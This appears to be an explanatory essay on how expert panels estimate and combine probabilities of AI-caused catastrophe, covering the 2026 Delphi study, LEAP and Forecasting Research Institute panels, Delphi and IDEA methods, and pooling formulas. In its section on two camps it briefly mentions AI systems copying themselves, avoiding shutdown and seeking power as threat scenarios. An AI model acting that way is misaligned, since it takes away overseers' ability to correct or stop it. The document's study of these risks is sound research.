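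Setting tiers directly by expected loss also avoids the error in Cox's example. With a line at 0.15, the risk at 0.12 falls below and the risks at 0.21 and 0.27 fall above. Tiers still hide the differences between risks within them, but a risk with a smaller expected loss is never placed in a higher tier than one with a larger expected loss. However, the estimates have to be good enough to place a risk on the correct side of the line, and the Oxford group accept that for some harms they are not.

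They think numbers suit cybersecurity best, because past attacks provide a baseline, organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably breach weak systems before well-defended ones. They think the severity of losing control over an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and they doubt that numbers suit damage to fundamental rights at all. In such cases they would describe representative scenarios in advance. The top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully happened, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had. Outsiders could check such a tier against events, but they could not learn from it how likely the top tier was.

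### What 272 experts meant by "catastrophic"

The 2026 Delphi study, in which experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers in between, does give probabilities. In 18 of the 24 risk areas, Saeri and colleagues report an average probability of at least 10% that AI causes catastrophic harm by September 2030. The estimate assumes that governments and organisations continue as they are and add no new safeguards specific to AI. "Catastrophic" was the top level of a five-level scale that covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how the scale worked:

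| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
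| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The entries in the bottom row differ greatly in severity. US regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also think some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. The panel gave each risk a single probability for the whole row, so nobody knows how much of that probability is for deaths.

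A quotation published by the University of Queensland (2026) describes at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is the chance of at least one of these outcomes, but a hurried reader may remember only the million deaths.

Ordinary crime may also be enough to reach the financial threshold. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a loss of $50 billion between two levels. The published scale also doesn't state whether the losses are for a single event, a year or the whole five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years at the same rate. Only losses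 caused by AI should count, but an expert who added up five years of them across the world could reach "catastrophic" without imagining any disaster.

At the low end, the scale hardly separates anything. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* highlights a comment from one panellist, who called the question "severely flawed" because AI had already caused substantial harm. The panellist's example was 200 graphic designers each losing a year's income of $50,000. That total of $10 million is well inside the "substantial" band, and 20 designers would be enough to reach that band. The lower levels are therefore almost irrelevant for worldwide harm over five years, and nearly all the information is in how experts divided their points between the top levels.

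Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line only a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could also move a risk across the line. False information, for example, averaged 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

Readers also cannot add the 18 risks together. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 categories, the chance would be 10%. The researchers did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

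### Why another panel gave far lower numbers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same forecasters about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel with 339 experts, and LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the general public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The Delphi panel's highest average was 21.5%.

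| | Delphi study | LEAP Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or an equivalent in eight other areas | Death of more than 10% of the world's population |
| Scenario | No new AI-specific safeguards, or cost-effective ones | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Experts | 34 to 163 specialists per risk | A standing panel that answers on all topics |
| Form of answer | 100 points shared among five levels | A probability for one event |
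| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The threshold for harm probably matters most. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's figure for deaths. If we assume, for illustration, that an event with 100 times as many deaths is ten times less likely, then an event with 800 times as many deaths is about 28 times less likely. A probability of 21.5% would fall to 0.8%, close to the LEAP experts' 1%.

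Another LEAP question supports this explanation. The organisers asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a one-in-four chance by 2031, but that figure assumes that such an event does happen by 2050. The overall chance by 2031 is therefore about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. (These are rough figures, because multiplying medians needn't give the median of the products.)

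So with a threshold of $100 billion, LEAP's experts also gave a probability in the teens. The Delphi panel was still more pessimistic, because it gave similar probabilities to a single type of risk with a threshold of a million deaths. LEAP's smaller event requires only 50 deaths and can come from any kind of AI harm.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice between mean and median. If seven of ten experts say 1% and three say 50%, the mean is 15.7% and the median is 1%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, where a few high answers pull up the mean. The researchers have put their data online, so anyone can calculate the medians.

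The scenarios differ in what they hold fixed. The Delphi study's main scenario assumes no new safeguards for five years, whatever happens. LEAP fixes the speed of AI progress but lets governments react, and some of its forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. When the Delphi experts instead assumed "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by 10 points to 12%, and their estimate for competitive races between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these safeguards short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

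LEAP's experts give much higher forecasts if AI progress is rapid. The institute describes the rapid scenario as about five times as dangerous as the slow one, which matches the forecasts for 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%). For 2030, the rapid forecast is more than twelve times the slow one, but it is still only 1%, so even certainty about rapid progress would not close the gap.

The panels also contained different people. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, especially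 about their own subject, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They still chose specialists because they thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. Experts do not always give higher estimates, though, since LEAP's superforecasters thought the smaller harm event more likely than its experts did.

The form of the question may also have pushed the Delphi figures up. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), showed that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given. With five levels, an even spread puts 20% on "catastrophic". If an expert believes the true figure is 2% but drifts a quarter of the way towards an even spread, they will answer 6.5%. This might help explain why all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, still had at least a 5%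 chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures in place. Real worry could produce the same result, and the study can't separate the two. But wording can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. In one survey of the public about human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

Even the order of the risks depends on the question. When every Delphi expert chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24. On the severity scale, where only people who claimed relevant knowledge gave ratings, it came twentieth.

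The researchers still compare their results with official limits on risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks. These frameworks limit how often disasters should happen, so the comparison treats the panel's averages as estimates of real frequencies, which the paper warns against.

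The conclusion would hold, however, even if the Delphi panel's 10% were a hundred times too high. Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams, one of the frameworks the paper cites, the case for reducing a risk strengthens once the yearly chance of failure passes 1 in 10,000. A hundredth of the panel's figure would still be about 1 in 5,000 a year. The LEAP experts' lowest figure, 0.08% by 2030, is roughly 1 in 6,000 a year, for an event that would kill far more people than any dam failure. The two panels' figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but both are above the threshold for dams.

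## Does discussion help a diverse panel judge better?

An ordinary meeting can make a group's judgement worse, so discussion may not help experts whose answers differ by a factor of a hundred. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a report for the American research institute RAND, warned that whoever talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. He added that members feel pressure to conform, and that much of what they say in meetings is meant to further their own interests rather than solve the problem.

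Rank and speaking order also distort the estimates. If the most senior person opens with "about 10%", a junior colleague who had 1% in mind would have to contradict her in public to say so, and may say 5% instead. The next speaker then takes the two fairly high figures as independent evidence, even though the colleague said 5% partly because of the 10%.

Meetings are also more likely to bring up facts that everyone already knows. Suppose six experts meet, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that they know. A fact that all six know has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of coming up, while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. Sharing the second fact would be more useful, because everyone's estimate already reflects the first.

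### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced in 1953, replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical form. Panellists first say which issues matter, and the organisers turn the replies into questions with numerical answers. Each panellist answers alone and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers), and ask anyone whose answer falls outside the quartiles to explain it. Panellists may revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The group's judgement is the mean or median of the last round. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior panellist can disagree with a senior one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

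Rowe and Wright recommend using 5 to 20 experts from different fields, running about three rounds, and asking every expert for reasons, not only the outliers. The advice on reasons comes from their own experiment, in which some panellists simply answered again, some saw the group's averages without the reasons behind them, and some saw other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, their forecasts tended to become more accurate. The others made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy.

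In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), panellists discuss the questions but do not decide the answers together. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give instructions for each step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Panellists first investigate the questions on their own and send in private estimates. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion, asking, for instance, what could make the true value very high or very low. Afterwards, each panellist makes a new private estimate, and the organisers average these.

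When the answer is a quantity, each panellist answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The organisers then stretch or shrink all the ranges to the same level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess and C the stated confidence in percent, the 80% range runs from B − (B − L) × 80/C to B + (U − B) × 80/C. For example, an expert who gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 50 and a best guess of 20, with 60% confidence, gets an 80% range from 6.7 to 60. This straight-line stretch is only a convenience, so experts see the result and can correct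 it. People are less overconfident when they state their own level of confidence than when they are asked directly for an 80% range. For the probability of a single event, the protocol doesn't ask for a level of confidence, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

IDEA is less anonymous than Delphi, because people who defend an estimate in discussion often reveal that it is theirs. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that keeping the final estimate strictly anonymous largely makes up for this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow the IDEA protocol in their AI risk work for the non-profit SaferAI, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

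The Sheffield method, or SHELF, aims for agreement. Experts write down their judgements privately, and a facilitator then reveals them and leads a discussion. The group must then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the judgements and hearing the discussion. An expert can keep her own view while accepting that such an observer would give some weight to the opposing one.

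In an overview for the OECD, Baret, Révai and colleagues write that facilitated discussion suits small, mixed groups and complex questions, but depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. Hanea and colleagues object that reaching consensus through discussion makes a result harder to verify and reproduce. Anyone who has the final estimates from IDEA can recompute the average, whereas with SHELF, outsiders have to trust that the view the group attributed to an impartial observer was not simply that of its most persuasive member.

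### How much structured discussion helps

Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

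The 12 studies that favoured Delphi are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only five found a statistically significant gain, and two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi was better only slightly, or only in some conditions. In one of these seven, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field, but less accurate on questions outside it. Many of the experiments also used students as participants.

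Dalkey's experiments are typical. He asked students to estimate quantities they didn't know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions in meetings and others through anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the better answer to 13 questions and the meetings to 7, but if the two methods were equally good, questionnaires would still win at least 13 out of 20 about 13% of the time. In another experiment, 23 people saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, which improved the group's answer to eight questions and worsened it for four. They then talked in groups of two or three, which improved nine answers and worsened eight.

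In a more realistic test of IDEA, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which could later be checked. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, a difference of only one question in 13. The study also had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

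A large gain from discussion can come mostly from one person correcting a mistake, as an example in the IDEA guide shows. A group predicted the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating pest, on one reef. The group's average fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three people changed their answers, and most of the improvement in the average came from one participant who realised during the discussion that their 60 should have been 0.6. Everyone else had started at 0.5 or below, so the group's median was already close to the truth.

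Panels on AI risk could gain from such corrections, since experts can easily interpret a word like "catastrophic" differently. But when a panel already uses the median, removing one outlier changes little. Discussion would help more if many members had misread the question in the same way, or if one member knew something that changed everyone's view.

Discussion could also do harm by making people's errors more alike. Hanea and colleagues looked for this effect in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where 150 IDEA participants answered questions on 155 political, economic and military events. The participants' answers were about as closely related after discussion as before it. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* likewise found only a modest loss of independence, and better group accuracy made up for it. IDEA panels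 have also predicted which scientific findings would replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. The answers to all these questions soon become known, which gives people a reason to look for their mistakes that they lack with long-range questions about AI.

Busy experts may not complete the procedure. Baret and colleagues describe how the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests for humans. After a first survey, the experts discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting and often said how they would now change their ratings. The organisers then invited them to repeat the survey, but none did. Their recorded ratings therefore stayed far apart, although they had agreed on much in the discussion, and the OECD began to rely more on direct tests of AI systems. Collecting new ratings during the meeting might have avoided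 part of the problem.

### When diversity helps

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, and a simple identity shows by how much. If x stands for each member's estimate, m for their average and t for the true value, then:

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their answers. Suppose three experts estimate how many serious AI incidents a country will have next year, and the true number turns out to be 22.

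| Panel | Estimates | Group average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 12, 18, 30 | 20 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Similar | 12, 15, 18 | 15 | 55 | 6 | 49 |
| Mixed, with a wild guess | 12, 18, 60 | 30 | 520 | 456 | 64 |

The members of the similar panel are slightly better judges on average than those of the mixed panel, but their group error is 12 times as large because all three guess too low. The wild guess makes the spread eight times as wide, but it also increases the group's error because it raises the members' average error by more than it raises the spread. Diversity therefore helps when people who think differently are also reasonably good judges. The identity also applies to probabilities, where the squared error is the Brier score for one event. An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts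 do on average.

Even so, Dalkey found that the more a group's answers to a question differed, the larger the group's error tended to be. This is consistent with the identity, because people both disagree more and make larger individual errors on hard questions.

Shared training, sources or employers push experts' errors in the same direction. If n experts' errors are equally large on average and every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging their judgements removes only as much random error as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent experts. With r = 0.1, the 163 experts who rated lack of transparency in the 2026 Delphi study would be equivalent to 9.5 independent ones, and adding more experts could not raise that above 10. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI risk experts, but many of them read the same papers and know the same few companies. In the extreme case, panellists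 all have the same information and so have none to exchange. One study in Rowe and Wright's review tested a panel like this, and Delphi brought no gain.

The evidence on panel size is mixed. In Dalkey's data, accuracy kept improving up to 29 people, the largest group he tried. In the reef study, pooling the judgements of all 58 participants gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine. A publisher may do better to make its panel more diverse than to make it larger.

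### How the choice of members shapes the answer

The usual ways of finding experts make this harder. In the reef study, experience, affiliation and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy, and nobody had recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet men's 80% ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women, whose ranges were slightly wider.

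The IDEA guide suggests accepting anyone who can understand the questions, then looking for variety in age, gender, culture and profession. These traits are used as proxies for variety in how people think, but they may be poor proxies for AI risk. A panel could have members from every continent and age group who all met through the same AI safety conferences.

Recruiting through personal contacts has the same weakness. When the OECD wanted a larger panel, it approached 170 experts, 119 of whom had been suggested by its existing group. Baret and colleagues also found that industry researchers were often uneasy about taking part because of business secrecy. A panel may therefore lack the people who know the most about unreleased systems, and discussion among the other members can't supply that knowledge.

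### Two camps on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and had them argue at length. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts worked alone and in teams. The institute offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, by the end the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

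Those who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that regulators would keep AI away from critical systems. Those who gave high figures replied that people would let AI run these systems because it would do so more efficiently, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

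Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. In both groups, those who predicted the others' answers best gave lower estimates of the risk, which may be because they are better forecasters. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their success may partly reflect that shared background.

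In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, 11 sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group, all specialists, went from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the arguments.

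Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of their post objected that the sceptics' summary omitted the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. So some misunderstanding may have remained after all those hours of discussion.

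The participants also looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned group cared most about progress in controlling AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that changed one side's view would often not change the other's.

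The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

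They also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both sides have a fair complaint, because long arguments about the future often fail at some step, and a forecaster who waits for precedents will recognise anything new too late.

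The study shows that eight weeks of argument can do little to narrow the disagreement in a divided panel. It doesn't show that experts in general fall into two camps, because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed. They found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

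If each of these 22 people held their own group's final median, an index that averaged their answers would show about 10%. Neither group believes that figure, and the index would show the same level if all 22 had said 10%. The median would depend even more on who was on the panel. It would drop from 10% to 0.12% if a single sceptic replaced a member of the concerned group, and jump to 20% if a concerned expert replaced a sceptic. The mean would move by only 0.9 points with each replacement, but whoever chose the panel could still set it almost anywhere between the two groups' medians.

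More rounds won't solve this. Rowe and Wright advise against pressing for consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons to differ. Baret and colleagues accept two or three estimates where experts belong to distinct schools of thought, and the IDEA guide recommends publishing every final estimate alongside the average. For the 2023 panel, that would mean showing both 0.12% and 20%, the size of each camp, and how its members joined the panel.

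## Which formula should combine the experts' answers?

Publishing two estimates suits a panel with two clear camps, but many panels' answers are more evenly spread, and most indices show a single number. The publisher then needs a formula to combine several probabilities into one, a step statisticians call pooling. Suppose five experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within ten years at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The formulas below treat all five experts alike, though a publisher could give more weight to those with better records.

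The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts, n:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the five answers is 52.6 / 5, or 10.5%, and the median is 2%. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers, is (0.5 + 2 + 10) / 3, or 4.2%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 10%, for example, becomes odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The formula multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

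O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O)

Averaging the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) gives the same result, so this is a kind of logarithmic pool. The five experts' log-odds are −6.91, −5.29, −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41. Their average is −3.74, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 42, or a probability of 2.3%.

Extremising pushes a pooled probability further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. For example, a factor of 1.5 changes a pooled probability of 2.3% (log-odds of −3.74) to 0.37% (log-odds of −5.61).

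| Formula | Pooled probability | If "high" starts at 10% and "low" means below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.5% | High |
| Trimmed mean | 4.2% | Medium |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | Medium |
| Median | 2% | Medium |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 0.37% | Low |

The publisher could therefore report any of the three levels from the same answers. The formula matters this much because the answers are far apart and some are close to zero. If the experts had said 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the mean and median would both be 40%, and the geometric mean of odds would be 39%.

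### Properties that conflict

Publishers often merge or split categories, and the probabilities should still add up when they do. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, so the total is 100%. The probabilities from the geometric mean of odds add up to only 97%, and the medians to 75%. The 2026 Delphi study's mean points for its five levels of severity also add up to 100, which is one argument for publishing means.

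Another problem with rescaling the geometric means to add up to 100% is that the combined chance of catastrophe can depend on whether the question splits it by cause. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One attributes 9 percentage points to misuse and 1 to loss of control, while the other does the reverse. The geometric means for misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe are 3%, 3% and 90%. After rescaling, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%, although both experts said 10%. If the publisher had asked only about catastrophe in general, the formula would have given 10%.

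The arithmetic mean does worse when new evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether the answers are updated before or after they are averaged. Suppose the five experts see evidence that they all consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each of them should triple their odds. If the publisher averages their updated answers, the mean is 19.8%. If the publisher instead triples the odds of the old mean, 10.5%, the result is 26.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% either way, a property called external Bayesianity. The median is also unaffected by the order, at 5.8%, because tripling everyone's odds leaves the same expert in the middle. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that a formula without this property lets someone shift the result by choosing when to disclose information.

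A single extreme answer also affects the formulas differently. If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 80%, the mean rises from 10.5% to 18.5%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 2.3% to 3.3%. If the least worried expert moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.6%, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero. On a panel of five, the mean is always at least a fifth of the highest answer, so one member who says 50% keeps it at 10% or more whatever the others say. The median and trimmed mean stay the same through all of these changes, but they would do so even if the expert with the extreme answer knew something important.

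Statisticians had proposed many pooling formulas by 1986, when Genest and Zidek surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*. No ordinary formula has all the properties one might want. Dietrich and List set out a theorem for cases with more than two possible outcomes. If a formula leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged and works out the probability of each event only from the experts' probabilities for that event, it must be an arithmetic mean, with equal or unequal weights. But an arithmetic mean handles new evidence consistently only if one expert gets all the weight. Genest likewise found that two appealing requirements together lead to a formula that ignores all but one expert.

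Pooling can also make events look related when every expert considers them unrelated. Suppose one expert gives each of two unrelated disasters a 10% chance and another gives each 50%. Their probabilities for both disasters happening are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But the average for each disaster alone is 30%, and 30% of 30% is 9%. Dietrich and List report that geometric formulas can have the same fault, though they doubt that a formula must preserve independence that is merely accidental. Readers of an index should therefore not multiply its pooled probabilities to estimate the chance of several harms happening together.

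### Why averaging calibrated forecasts gives an underconfident one

Averaging can also spoil calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and less decisive than it should be.

An example shows why. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 100 of them will have a serious accident. Two inspectors run different tests. Each test flags 60% of the systems that will have an accident and 10% of the others, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. Each inspector therefore flags 60 dangerous systems and 90 safe ones, and gives a flagged system a 40% chance of an accident. The other 850 systems include 40 dangerous ones, so she gives those 4.7%. Both inspectors are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not:

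| Test results | Systems | Average of the two forecasts | Share that have accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the system | 45 | 40% | 80% |
| One test flags it | 210 | 22% | 23% |
| Neither test flags it | 745 | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The average is too close to the overall rate of 10%, whether the inspectors' answers are above or below it. When both inspectors say 40%, each has allowed for the overall rate and added evidence that the other lacks. The correct calculation multiplies their odds and divides once by the overall odds, so that the overall rate counts only once: (2/3 × 2/3) / (1/9) = 4, which is a probability of 80%. Dietrich and List call such formulas multiplicative pooling, and recommend them when experts hold entirely separate evidence.

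If the two inspectors had run the same test, the second flag would add no information and 40% would be right. For experts who have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it, Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling. Discussion moves a panel towards this case, because people hear one another's evidence before giving their final answers. So a publisher who runs a Delphi or IDEA panel has less reason to correct the average than one who sends out a single questionnaire.

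Real experts are also seldom calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, showed that averaging experts' probability distributions tends to produce a wider distribution. This harms the forecast if the experts' ranges were already wide enough, but helps if they were too narrow. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by the risk analyst Stephen Hora showing that the average of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. The widening can therefore offset the experts' overconfidence, but the two effects may not be the same size.

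The average forecast's spread depends on how much the experts disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average becomes more underconfident as disagreement grows, if the individual forecasts are realistic. But more disagreement also improves the average's score when the quality of the individual forecasts is held constant.

Experts' ranges can also be combined by averaging their end points, as the IDEA protocol does. If one expert's 80% range for next year's serious incidents is 10 to 20 and another's is 40 to 50, this gives 25 to 35. The linear pool, which averages the two distributions, gives a wide distribution with two humps. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging at matching percentiles gives a sharper forecast than the linear pool and keeps the shape of the individual forecasts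 when they share one. That suits experts who differ slightly. In this example, though, both experts think a number between 25 and 35 is unlikely, so the two humps represent the panel better.

### The evidence for extremising

Since averages of good forecasts tend to be underconfident, many forecasters extremise them. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula:

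t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Multiplying the log-odds of the experts' mean probability by a constant *a* greater than 1 moves the mean away from 50%. "Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme" (Baron et al., 2014) gives two reasons for doing this. First, random error near the ends of the scale pulls the mean towards 50%. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert can overshoot by at most one point but can undershoot by much more. Second, people who know they lack information give less extreme probabilities. A forecaster who says 60% may be allowing for facts she hasn't seen, but if everyone says 60% on different evidence, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident.

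Baron and colleagues tested this in a tournament on international politics, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They looked for the value of a that gave the lowest (best) Brier score on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by how highly they rated their own expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
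|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains are large, and after extremising, the less expert group scored better than the more expert one. But Baron and colleagues chose each factor using the known outcomes, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller. They also found later cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

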